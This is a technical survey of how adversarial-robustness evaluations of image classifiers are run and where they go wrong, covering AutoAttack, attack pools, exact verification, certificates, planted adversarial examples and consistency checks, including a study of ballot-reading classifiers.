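Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defense, not as the ultimate attack. A network that passes still needs testing with further attacks, especially ones designed for that defense.

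Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on this test, which had more than 120 evaluations at the time. They rerun AutoAttack themselves on the submitted networks, under the ℓ∞ bound with ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They accept only networks that meet three conditions.

- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero. Otherwise only attacks without gradients can work, and these usually do worse.
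- Its computation has no random component. Randomness makes both gradient-based and black-box searches less effective, and it changes what robust accuracy means, since one image can get different answers.
- It does not solve an optimization problem each time it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or expensive.

These conditions exclude some defenses that may be useful, and Croce and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias the leaderboard. They chose reliable scores over wider coverage because defenses that break the conditions often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They said they would relax a condition once a reliable standard test existed for the networks it excludes.

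AutoAttack now prints a warning when a network appears to violate a condition, and another when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. In 2021, the second warning applied to only one entry, Xiao and colleagues' network. The 0.2-point threshold is strict, but the warning cannot appear if Square Attack fails too. Adaptive attacks have since broken defenses that scored well under AutoAttack.

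For this reason, Croce and colleagues also accept evaluations from outside researchers, including adaptive attacks. A separate column shows the lowest accuracy from any evaluation. The leaderboard can correct an AutoAttack score that is too high, but only if someone attacks that entry.

### References built from a pool of attacks

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one ε but doesn't show how much further a better attack might lower it. A larger pool of attacks gives at least a partial answer.

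The method uses attacks that report the smallest change they found for each image. A robustness curve shows the share of images that need a change larger than ε, so it starts at the clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. To combine the attacks, the method takes the smallest change that any of them found for each image. If one attack finds changes of 2, 5 and 8 on three images and another finds 3, 4 and 9, the combined result is 2, 4 and 8. The robustness curve for these combined values is the attack frontier, which applies the union rule at every ε.

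Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025), in *AttackBench*, built such a reference from 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. They allowed each one at most 2,000 passes per image and kept the best altered image it had found, even if the attack would have returned a worse one. They then scored each attack by how close its curve came to the frontier. Scionis and colleagues, who use the same score, call it the attack optimality index:

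index = (c · ε_end − A_attack) / (c · ε_end − A_frontier)

Here c is the clean accuracy, ε_end is the point where the frontier reaches zero, and each A is the area under a curve from 0 to ε_end. The product c · ε_end is the area for an attack that never fools the network.

Suppose the clean accuracy is 0.9, the frontier ends at ε = 10, and the areas are 5 for the attack and 4 for the frontier. A useless attack would leave an area of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The attack removes 9 − 5 = 4 and the frontier removes 9 − 4 = 5, so the index is 4/5 = 0.8.

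The area under the curve is also the average size of the change needed per image, with images that the network already misclassifies counted as 0 and larger values capped at ε_end. The areas of 5 and 4 therefore mean that the attack needs an average change of 5, while the pool needs 4. The index doesn't show whether the attack needs slightly larger changes on every image or matches the pool on most images and fails completely on a few.

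An index of 1 means that an attack matched the best result in the pool on every image, but not necessarily that it found the smallest possible changes. If someone adds a stronger attack that lowers the frontier's area from 4 to 3, with the same endpoint, the index in the example falls from 0.8 to 4/6, or about 0.67, although the original attack has not changed.

On Xiao and colleagues' network, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks had finished. In a pool of only those three, the best attack could have an index close to 1 while missing many vulnerable images. AttackBench includes this network, and its pool has no black-box attacks, so its scores for it have the same limitation.

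### What AttackBench found

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ bound, targeted APGD had the highest average index (97.6%), followed by APGD (97.5%). Ordinary PGD scored 93.2%. No attack reached 100% under any bound, so even the best one missed errors that others found. Most of the leading attacks set the step size independently of the gradient's size and reduce it as the search proceeds.

The choice of loss may explain a much larger difference on ImageNet. APGD's original code scored 39.1% under the ℓ∞ bound, while a version from the AdvLib library scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code used cross-entropy and AdvLib used DLR by default. The two versions performed similarly on CIFAR-10, so someone who compared them only there would not have expected the gap.

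In another library, APGD scored low because the default was five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller changes. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. In their later summary, they warn that a model certified with a poor attack could still be easy to fool, and they advise checking library code before relying on it in safety or regulatory work.

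### Pools against AutoAttack on 13 defenses

Scionis and colleagues used the index to choose combinations of attacks. They began with an empty set and repeatedly added whichever attack, or extra steps for an attack already in the set, raised the average index most per additional pass. The pool contained seven gradient-based methods, with random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. They built the combinations on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each network and bound.

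The table compares the largest combination, which uses up to 12,000 passes per image, with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks. The ℓ1 bound limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

| Bound | Index equal to or higher than AutoAttack's | Accuracy at the usual ε equal to or lower than AutoAttack's | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
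| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The clearest improvement was under the ℓ2 bound. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3%, while the new combination reduced it to 15.5%. Under the ℓ∞ bound, the most common in research, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger at the usual ε, although it averaged at most 6,691 passes per image on these networks.

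The index favors the new combinations, because Scionis and colleagues chose them to maximize it. They also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by linear interpolation between ten values of ε, which adds some error. For a claim about robustness at 8/255, the accuracy at 8/255 matters more than the index. An evaluator who can run both tests can combine them under the union rule.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to reject a weak defense early. Suppose that defense A has been through the full 12,000 passes and a new defense B only 4,000. If B's curve already lies below A's at every ε, one can stop and prefer A, because more passes can't raise B's curve. This comparison holds for the chosen attacks, but it doesn't prove that A is more robust, because A's curve is also only an upper bound and a new attack might lower it below B's.

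The pool also contains no black-box attacks. Scionis and colleagues state that the pool does not faithfully evaluate defenses that mask gradients or use operations without a derivative. AutoAttack has an advantage for these defenses because it includes the black-box Square Attack.

### Rankings that change with ε

Two defenses can rank differently over a full curve than at a single value of ε. At the usual ℓ2 bound of 0.5, AutoAttack left 71.1% accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues and 58.9% on one that Maini and colleagues had trained against three kinds of bound. The second network was ahead at larger values of ε and had a slightly larger area under its whole curve, at 60.4% of the best area the tested defenses could reach together, compared with 59.5% for the first.

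Scionis and colleagues ranked the defenses by AutoAttack accuracy at ten values of ε. Under the ℓ2 bound, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under the ℓ∞ bound, all ten ImageNet defenses moved by at least two. Some movement is unavoidable, because the ranking nearly matches the ranking by clean accuracy at a very small ε, while at a very large ε every defense's accuracy is close to zero and tiny differences decide the order.

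The ranking of defenses also depends on the type of bound. The CIFAR-10 network with the largest area for the ℓ∞ bound was in the bottom half for ℓ0 (which limits how many pixels may change), ℓ1 and ℓ2. A claim that one defense is more robust than another therefore needs to specify both the type of bound and ε, however strong the attacks are.

### A score that needs no attack

In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) proposed ranking models without attacking them. They hypothesize that a robust model is most sensitive around the visible structure of an image, while a fragile model's sensitivity is scattered. Their method, structural gradient alignment, measures this with a few unlabeled public images.

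1. Run the model on an image and take its own answer as the label.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for that answer with respect to the pixels.
3. Replace the gradient entries with their signs, optionally dropping the smallest entries first.
4. Smooth the image and the gradient map if desired, and mark the strongest edges in each.
5. Measure how well the two sets of edges match, then average over all the images.

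One measure of the match is the Dice score, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A and B are the two sets of edge pixels. If the image has 100 edge pixels, the gradient map has 80, and 45 are in both, the score is 90/180 = 0.5.

Wang and colleagues tested 38 models, including image classifiers, models that match images with text, and language models that answer questions about images. They compared the rankings with those from 50-step PGD. With ten photographs of faces or places, the two methods agreed on the order of 83.72% of model pairs on average, compared with about 50% for random ordering. The best earlier method they tested was 9.38 points lower. When they shuffled the locations of the gradient entries, agreement dropped to 62.08%, so the pattern of sensitivity carries information.

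The method ranked 14 image classifiers in 18.2 seconds, while AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to test one of them on 1,000 images. Wang and colleagues propose using the method as a first screening before full attacks.

The Dice score requires no attack, but it still depends on gradients. If a network is so confident that its cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, the gradient map has no edges and the Dice score is zero. This would make the network look fragile, whereas the same rounding makes PGD overestimate its robustness, and neither result would be evidence of how robust the network really is.

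PGD and AutoAttack ordered three of the 91 pairs among the 14 classifiers differently. Wang and colleagues checked which attack their own score supported. With settings chosen without any robustness ranking, the score agreed with AutoAttack in 99.0% of comparisons on face images and 71.3% on images of places. With settings chosen to fit the PGD ranking, it agreed with PGD in 84.7% and 90.7%. Because the result depends on which of the 4,608 possible settings is used, the score cannot independently settle which attack is right. The disagreement may also come from the perturbation size rather than the strength of the attacks, because the PGD test used ε = 8/255 and the AutoAttack results were for 4/255.

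Wang and colleagues call both rankings references and neither attack ground truth. This is sensible, but it makes a disagreement between the rankings hard to interpret. One of the seven models that match images with text ranked as the most robust under PGD but usually fifth under the new score. Moving this model alone to fifth place in the PGD ranking would raise the agreement on face images from 80.10% to 96.95%. PGD may have missed many errors on this model, or the score may have ranked it too low. A stronger attack on all seven models could show that PGD was wrong, if it fooled this one far more often than PGD did. If it found no new errors, the question would remain open.

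## Tests with known answers: verified models and planted adversarial examples

When two attacks disagree about a small network, a verifier can sometimes settle the question. This program takes one image and either finds an allowed change that makes the network err or proves that no such change exists. If it returns an answer for every test image, the evaluator knows the true robust accuracy and can grade any attack against it.

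### A network as a list of constraints

Most layers of a network compute weighted sums, usually with a ReLU function between them. ReLU, y = max(x, 0), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is linear on either side of zero. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses this to turn the search for an adversarial example into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints where some variables may only be 0 or 1.

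Suppose the input x of one ReLU can range from l to u, with l negative and u positive. A variable a records whether the ReLU is on (1) or off (0), and four constraints replace the function:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

Suppose l = −2 and u = 3. If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then allows only x ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x, and the first then allows only x ≥ 0. In both cases, y equals the ReLU's output.

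The program also requires that no pixel changes by more than ε and that some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if there is no solution, the image is robust.

1. Compute l and u for every ReLU, given the allowed changes to the image. A ReLU whose input can't change sign needs no variable a.
2. Let every remaining a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem much easier to solve. If it has no solution even now, the image is robust.
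3. Otherwise, pick one a, set it to 0 and then to 1, and solve both cases.
4. Repeat until a solution appears in which every a is 0 or 1, or until no case is left.

In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each ReLU that can switch, so solving time doesn't depend on network size alone. One of Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers, trained for provable robustness, has 4,804 ReLUs, but at ε = 0.1 only about 121 could switch for a typical image. The solver needed no case splits for more than 95% of the images and took 3.5 seconds on average. A network of the same design, trained on PGD images, had 546 ReLUs that could switch, and the solver took 136 seconds per image. It reached the 20-minute limit on some images, so that network's true robust accuracy is known only to lie between 92.79% and 95.79%.

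### How far attacks fell short of the exact answer

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, graded an attack by how close its changes came to the smallest that would fool the classifier. They tested an MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. For each of ten digits, and for each of the nine wrong classes, they first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss to look for a small change. They then used Reluplex, an earlier verifier for ReLU networks, to check whether a smaller change would also work, and narrowed the range until they knew the smallest change to within 0.001.

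Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches under the ℓ∞ bound. In those, the attack's changes averaged 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. On an adversarially trained version of the network, 81 searches finished, and the attack's changes averaged 0.211, compared with a true minimum of 0.193. The attack's changes were about 12% too large on both networks, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's change.

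These large misses happened because the gradient first led away from the nearest adversarial example and into a worse local solution nearby. Starting from random points helped little, but the attack found the known answer when it started a small step closer to it. If the attack did badly on a digit for one wrong class, it often did badly for the others too.

The attack gave a nearly correct estimate of the benefit of adversarial training because its error was similar on both networks. In the 35 cases where Reluplex finished its search on both, training multiplied the average smallest change by 4.2, compared with 4.3 when measured with the attack. But in seven of those cases, training reduced the smallest change.

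The effect of a 12% error in distance on robust accuracy depends on how many images have their nearest adversarial example just inside the bound. If an attack fools the network with a change of 0.21 when 0.19 would have been enough, a test at ε = 0.2 will wrongly count the image as robust.

Tjeng and colleagues measured robust accuracy directly and used PGD as the attack. The table shows four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for provable robustness at the ε in its row. The solver reached a definite answer for all 10,000 test images, so the exact column has no margin of error. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD found, excluding images the network already misclassified without an attack.

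| ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Vulnerable images PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 57% |

At ε = 0.1, relying on PGD alone would have given an error of about a quarter of a percentage point. At ε = 0.4, the error would have been almost ten points, and about one in six of the images that survived PGD was vulnerable. None of these networks was deliberately designed to hide its gradients.

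Tjeng and colleagues also checked which images PGD had missed. From a single random start, PGD usually succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate dropped sharply as that distance approached ε. They suggest that fewer starting points lead PGD to an adversarial example in such cases. Someone could therefore fake robustness by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the bound.

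### Bounds that nearly meet

Many networks are too large for a verifier to decide every image, but it can still prove that the network is robust on some of them. The true robust accuracy then lies between the certified accuracy from these proofs and the robust accuracy under an attack.

For an MNIST network from Zhang and colleagues at ε = 0.3, Croce and Hein report a certified lower bound of 93.32% on robust accuracy and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, an unusually narrow range of 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images. Accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy was 95.32%, which overestimates robust accuracy by 1.36 to 2.00 points.

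That error looks small because few images are vulnerable on this network. The network classified 9,838 images correctly, of which between 442 and 506 are vulnerable. The cross-entropy attack found 306 of these and missed between 31% and 40%. Square Attack found 441. The network's published accuracy under attack, 96.38%, was even further from the true value than the cross-entropy attack's estimate.

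The range is this narrow because the network's designers trained it to be easy to certify. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the training method, CROWN-IBP. It computes an upper bound on the loss that any allowed change to the input can cause and trains the network to lower that bound, whereas ordinary adversarial training lowers only the loss that PGD reaches.

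On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, their best network had a certified accuracy of 33.06% and an accuracy of 34.58% under a 200-step PGD attack, so PGD overestimated its robust accuracy by at most 1.52 points. But its clean accuracy was only 45.98%. Mądry and colleagues' uncertified network had almost that accuracy under AutoAttack and classified nearly twice as many clean images correctly. The networks on which attacks can be graded most precisely are therefore not typical of the ones researchers most want to test, and an attack that does well on them may not do as well on others.

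### Loose certificates

When the certified accuracy is far below the accuracy under attack, it is tempting to blame the attack. But a failed proof is no more an adversarial example than a failed attack is a proof. The gap has two parts:

accuracy under attack − certified accuracy = vulnerable images the attack missed + robust images the proof missed

and the evaluator sees only the total.

The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation (IBP), shows how a proof can miss a robust image. It replaces each pixel with the range of values it can take and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose that two neurons both compute x + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1, and that the correct class leads by

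1 + (first neuron) − (second neuron)

The two neurons always have the same value, so the lead is always 1 and the network never errs. But IBP bounds each neuron separately, between 0 and 2. These bounds allow the first to be 0 while the second is 2, which would give a lead of −1. The proof therefore fails, even though there is no error for an attack to find.

Another method, CROWN, expresses each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the input, so the two copies of x cancel. But it has to approximate any ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, and the errors add up. The convex adversarial polytope is an older method of the same kind, and its bounds are usually looser. Zhang and colleagues applied all three methods to MNIST networks that they had trained with IBP. Each row compares the methods on the same network.

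| ε | Convex adversarial polytope | CROWN | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.10% | 92.95% | 94.17% |
| 0.2 | 54.63% | 75.83% | 92.63% |
| 0.3 | 2.23% | 34.74% | 89.32% |
| 0.4 | 0.02% | 0.43% | 83.24% |

All these figures are valid lower bounds on robust accuracy. At ε = 0.3, an evaluator with only the first method would certify almost nothing, and might conclude that an attack that left 90% accuracy had missed nearly every adversarial example. IBP proves that the attack could have missed only a few. CROWN is normally tighter, but training had fitted these networks to IBP, so the best proof method depends on the network, as the best attack does. It makes sense to combine proofs as one combines attacks, counting an image as certified if any valid proof succeeds.

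Even with one verification method, the result depends on the solver. For the network in the first row of Tjeng and colleagues' table, the exact robust accuracy is 95.62%, and PGD gave 95.89%. When they switched from a commercial solver to a slower free one, it ran out of time on almost 4% of images and certified only 92.70%. The PGD figure was then 3.19 points above the certified one, but only 0.27 points of that gap came from adversarial examples that PGD missed.

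Verifiers have improved considerably since these studies. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, tightens CROWN's bounds by optimizing them on a graphics processor and, where they are still too loose, splits the problem into cases. The problems included classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and VGG-16, a 16-layer network for photographs that is far larger than the digit classifiers above. A network's inclusion does not mean that a tool verified it, since a tool can run out of time, in which case it scores nothing. One team added a statistical method for larger networks and inputs, but it gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

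The organizers usually don't know the right answers either. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If one tool reports a proof and another reports an error, the second must supply the altered input that causes it. The organizers then run the network on that input themselves and ignore any output the tool supplied.

### CLEVER and the estimated bound

Proofs are slow, so some researchers have tried instead to estimate a lower bound on the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. CLEVER, a score from 2018, is one such estimate. If the correct class leads by m, and the lead can't shrink faster than L per unit of distance anywhere nearby, no change smaller than m/L can cause an error. For example, a lead of 2 and a limit of 10 give a safe distance of 0.2.

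The true L is hard to find, so CLEVER measures the gradient at random points around the image and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope from the sample. If the sample misses the steepest region and the estimate is 4 instead of 10, the score is 0.5, although a change of just over 0.2 might fool the network.

Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before passing the image to an ordinary network. The rounding barely affects the network's predictions, but it is a staircase function, which is flat everywhere except at the jumps. The random points that CLEVER samples therefore almost never show any slope, and CLEVER computes its estimate as if the network's output were constant.

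CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp, which the theory allows. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a point on one as small as desired. Rounding inside a computer can have a similar effect, and CLEVER gives no warning when that happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is meant for people who know how the network works, and who can therefore treat the staircase as if it left the pixels unchanged when computing gradients. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network. With the runner-up as the wrong class, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 when each color was reduced to three bits, and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither kind of masking raised the score any more.

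This deals with the staircase but doesn't answer Goodfellow's objection, which concerns users who don't know about the masking. He had already granted that a user who does know may be able to remove it. Weng and colleagues also point out that CLEVER works on logits and so avoids a saturated softmax, but units deeper in the network can saturate too.

Their results show another difference between a bound and an estimate. They introduced a second version of CLEVER that accounts for the curvature of the loss surface, and compared it with the original on a CIFAR-10 network. With a randomly chosen wrong class, the original gave the higher score for 76% of images, by 55% on average. With the runner-up class, the new version gave the higher score for 82%, by 58% on average. If both scores were proven lower bounds, one could keep the higher one for each image, but they are estimates, so the higher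 one may just have the larger error.

### Planting an adversarial example

For most networks, neither exact verification nor a tight certificate is available. An evaluator can still create a known answer by changing the network, for each test image, so that an adversarial example must exist. The evaluator then checks whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare this to a unit test, a small check that programmers run on one piece of their code.

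1. Create 999 altered copies of the image at random points inside the bound, and one copy in a corner of the allowed region, with every pixel changed by exactly ε.
2. Run all the copies and the original through the network, and record the output of the second-to-last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has only two classes. Train it to put the original and the 999 inner copies in one class and the corner copy in the other.
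4. Check that the new layer classifies all of these correctly. If it can't, skip this image. If it can, the corner copy is an adversarial example for the new network.
5. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have about the same range as the original network's, since some attacks fail only when logits are very large or very small.
6. Run the attack from the original evaluation, with its original settings, and record whether it finds any allowed image in the other class.

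The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. A perfect attack would score 1, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also try random points inside the bound. If random guessing succeeds almost as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

Evaluators can make the test harder by using more inner copies or by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted image, which leaves less room for other errors around it. On a defense by Mustafa and colleagues, PGD and APGD succeeded less often as the boundary moved closer, while FAB always succeeded. The attacks ranked the same way on the real network, whose accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. A test can also be too hard, because the planted example may be harder to find than the real ones. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with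 the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. An attack fails the test if it doesn't reach that success rate on any version.

They applied the test to 13 published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. All 13 evaluations had overestimated robustness, and the test caught 11 of them:

- six ordinary classifiers, namely thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all, mixup inference, Adversarial Interpolation, and defenses by Mustafa and colleagues and by Sarkar and colleagues
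- two classifiers with an unusual final step, one by Verma and Swami that uses an ensemble and one by Pang and colleagues that picks the nearest class prototype
- three defenses that try to detect and reject adversarial images, by Roth, Shan and Yang and their respective colleagues.

Nobody had yet broken the defenses of Sarkar and Yang, so the test results for these two were predictions. Sarkar and colleagues' attack scored 0.04. Zimmermann and colleagues then found an error in the code that kept updating the network's normalization layers, so the network changed during the attack. After they froze these layers and raised the PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

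Yang and colleagues' attack targeted only the classifier, not the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues use two tests for defenses with a detector. In the first, the attack must find a planted image that the detector does not flag, and in the second, one that it does. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both. Yang and colleagues' attack scored 0.26 on the first and 0.63 on the second. A new attack that also imitated the features of an unaltered image scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to less than 12%.

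### Why passing is not enough

Two of the flawed evaluations passed the planted test. One was for EMPIR, a defense by Sen and colleagues that combines networks of different numerical precision. The attack in this evaluation worked, but the evaluators had set it to move each image away from the class the network predicted instead of the correct class. When the network had already misclassified an image, the attack could push it back to the correct class and raise the measured accuracy. The planted test can't expose this mistake because the new network always classifies the original image correctly, so the predicted and correct classes are the same.

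The other was for Feature Scatter, whose robustness cross-entropy attacks greatly overestimate. The test was too easy, since random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images, even with 9,999 inner copies instead of 999. Anyone who looked only at the attack's score on this test would have taken it as support for the overestimated robustness.

The test keeps most of the network but replaces its last layer, so it can miss a fault that comes from the original last layer or from competition among ten classes. The untargeted DLR loss needs a third logit, so it can't run unchanged. A planted example in a corner of the allowed region may also be easier to reach than the errors the network already had. An attack that misses the planted examples is too weak to support a claim of robustness, but finding them doesn't guarantee that it will find others.

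An attack that fails the test can still have found real adversarial images. For four of the 13 defenses, the improved attack that had broken the defense scored below 0.95. The low score suggests only that a better attack would find more such images.

### When the correct label changes

All these tests assume that an altered image keeps its original label. If a change within the bound makes a horse look like something else, the network's new answer may be correct, but the attack still counts as a success. The accuracy under attack is then no longer an upper bound on the robustness people care about. Exact verification has the same problem, because a solver checks the size of the change, not what the image looks like. Tjeng and colleagues left it to later research to determine which changes preserve an image's appearance.

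Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, a record at the time. They then showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the network, and estimated from the answers that the original label no longer fits about 10% of AutoAttack's images. A person would therefore score about 90% on this test, which puts the network about 16 points below human performance and 26 points below a perfect score.

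The study was small, so the 10% is a rough figure, and it comes from attacks on a very robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which images made to fool robust networks also fooled people more often than images made to fool ordinary networks. Spurious successes are therefore probably rarer on weak defenses, and they can't explain a fall from 60% to 1%. They matter more when comparing two strong networks whose scores differ by a few points. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that produce only images that people would still label the same way as the originals. Until such attacks exist, an evaluator can show a sample of the successful images to people who haven't seen the originals and ask them what they see.

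## A ballot-reading classifier and other failed attacks: how the errors are found

An evaluator can sometimes tell that an attack has failed by noticing an impossible robust accuracy, even without a verifier or a planted example. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports such results for networks that read marks on paper ballots.

A ballot scanner cuts out a small image of each bubble and decides whether the voter filled it in. Mahmood and colleagues considered how a compromised printing company could print bubbles that look empty to voters but are counted as votes by the scanner. They trained six kinds of classifier, none from a real voting machine, on grayscale images of 40 × 50 pixels. The classifiers ranged from a linear model with 2,001 weights to transformers with about 56 million. One training set had 42,679 bubbles, all clearly blank or clearly filled.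 A larger set added 423,703 artificial marks close to the border between blank and filled. For each test, the team attacked 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that the classifier had read correctly.

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, after training on the larger set. The first three attacks use the cross-entropy loss.

| ε | FGSM | PGD | APGD | APGD with the repaired loss |
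|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 72.1% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 75.1% | 16.6% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 66.8% | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 64.2% | 16.6% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 48.0% | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% |

At ε = 255/255, an attacker can turn any blank bubble into an exact copy of a filled one, so the true robust accuracy must be zero. Accuracy was still 16.6% under PGD and 64.4% under APGD. Accuracy under APGD also rose as ε grew, although a larger ε only gives the attacker more options. On a ResNet-20 trained on the smaller set, neither attack fooled the network on a single image at any ε.

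The cause was the rounding that makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish when a network is very confident. Mahmood and colleagues recorded the gradients during a 20-step PGD attack. For the network from the smaller set, every gradient entry was exactly zero at the first step on all 1,000 bubbles. For the network from the larger set, this happened on 179 of 1,000, close to the share that PGD never fooled.

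Lee and Chandrakasan described this in 2020 in an undefended CIFAR-10 network, whose cross-entropy loss was zero on an image that resisted attack. Mahmood and colleagues, however, believe that nobody had seen it in classifiers without a defense before their own work.

To repair the attack, the team used the DLR loss without its denominator, which requires a third-highest logit, because a ballot classifier has only two logits. This leaves the margin loss. With it, APGD fooled the network in the table on every image at 4/255, a change too faint to see. The network from the smaller set still had 100% accuracy at 8/255, but 50% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255.

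FGSM with cross-entropy also brought the second network down to 0% at 255/255, which is still puzzling because a gradient of zero should have left the images unchanged. That run may have differed from the others in some way.

Overestimating robustness matters here because an attacker needs few successes. Mahmood and colleagues consider a race with a two-point margin in which 12% of voters choose nobody. Under their assumptions, an attack that succeeds on one bubble in ten shifts the margin by 2.5 points and changes the winner.

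### Consistency checks and their exceptions

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist a year later. The reasoning is that an attacker with more information, more steps or more freedom should never do worse.

| What should happen | What it suggests if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| An attack with many steps beats a one-step attack. | The longer search is stuck, or its steps are too large. |
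| A white-box attack beats black-box attacks, such as one transferred from another model. | The model's gradients are masked. |
| A gradient-based attack beats a gradient-free one. | The gradients are masked, or the attacker uses them badly. |
| Random noise finds no errors that the gradient-based attack misses. | The gradient-based attack needs improvement. |
| More steps never lower the success rate, and eventually stop raising it. | If success still rises, the attack hasn't converged. If it falls, the code may discard earlier successes. |
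| A larger ε never lowers the success rate. | The attack is flawed. |
| With no limit on the change, the attack always succeeds. | Something other than robustness stops the attack. |

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and each of these checks has given misleading results. Many of the examples come from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which re-examined 13 published defenses and broke or weakened all of them.

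One of the 13 was an ensemble whose training encourages its member networks to disagree. In the original evaluation, iterative attacks beat FGSM, as they should, but they ran for only ten steps. The reported accuracy at ε = 0.01 was 48%. Tramèr and colleagues lowered it to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. More steps didn't lower it further, so the attack would also have passed the convergence check. Restarts still cut accuracy to 7%. An attack that starts from a heavily altered image and works back toward the original then lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times lowered it to 0%.

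The comparison with black-box attacks gave a correct warning about thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros. An adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on images made to fool a different network. Athalye and colleagues then reduced its accuracy to 30% with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the model normally but substitutes a smooth function for the encoding's jumps when computing gradients.

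But a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally if they started training from different random weights. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The k-winners-take-all paper relied on such attacks as its black-box test and reported accuracies of 13.1% and 50.0% for two networks. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step reduced these accuracies to 0% and 0.16%.

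Gradient-free attacks can miss weaknesses in randomized models, which give them inconsistent feedback. ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, withstood two gradient-free attacks in its original evaluation. When Tramèr and colleagues combined BPDA with averaging over 40 random deletions, accuracy fell from 35% to 15% on one network and from 50% to 32% on another. A near tie between a gradient-free attack and a gradient-based one also doesn't prove gradient masking, because the gradient-free attack can catch up if it runs long enough. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image and examining the cases where only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

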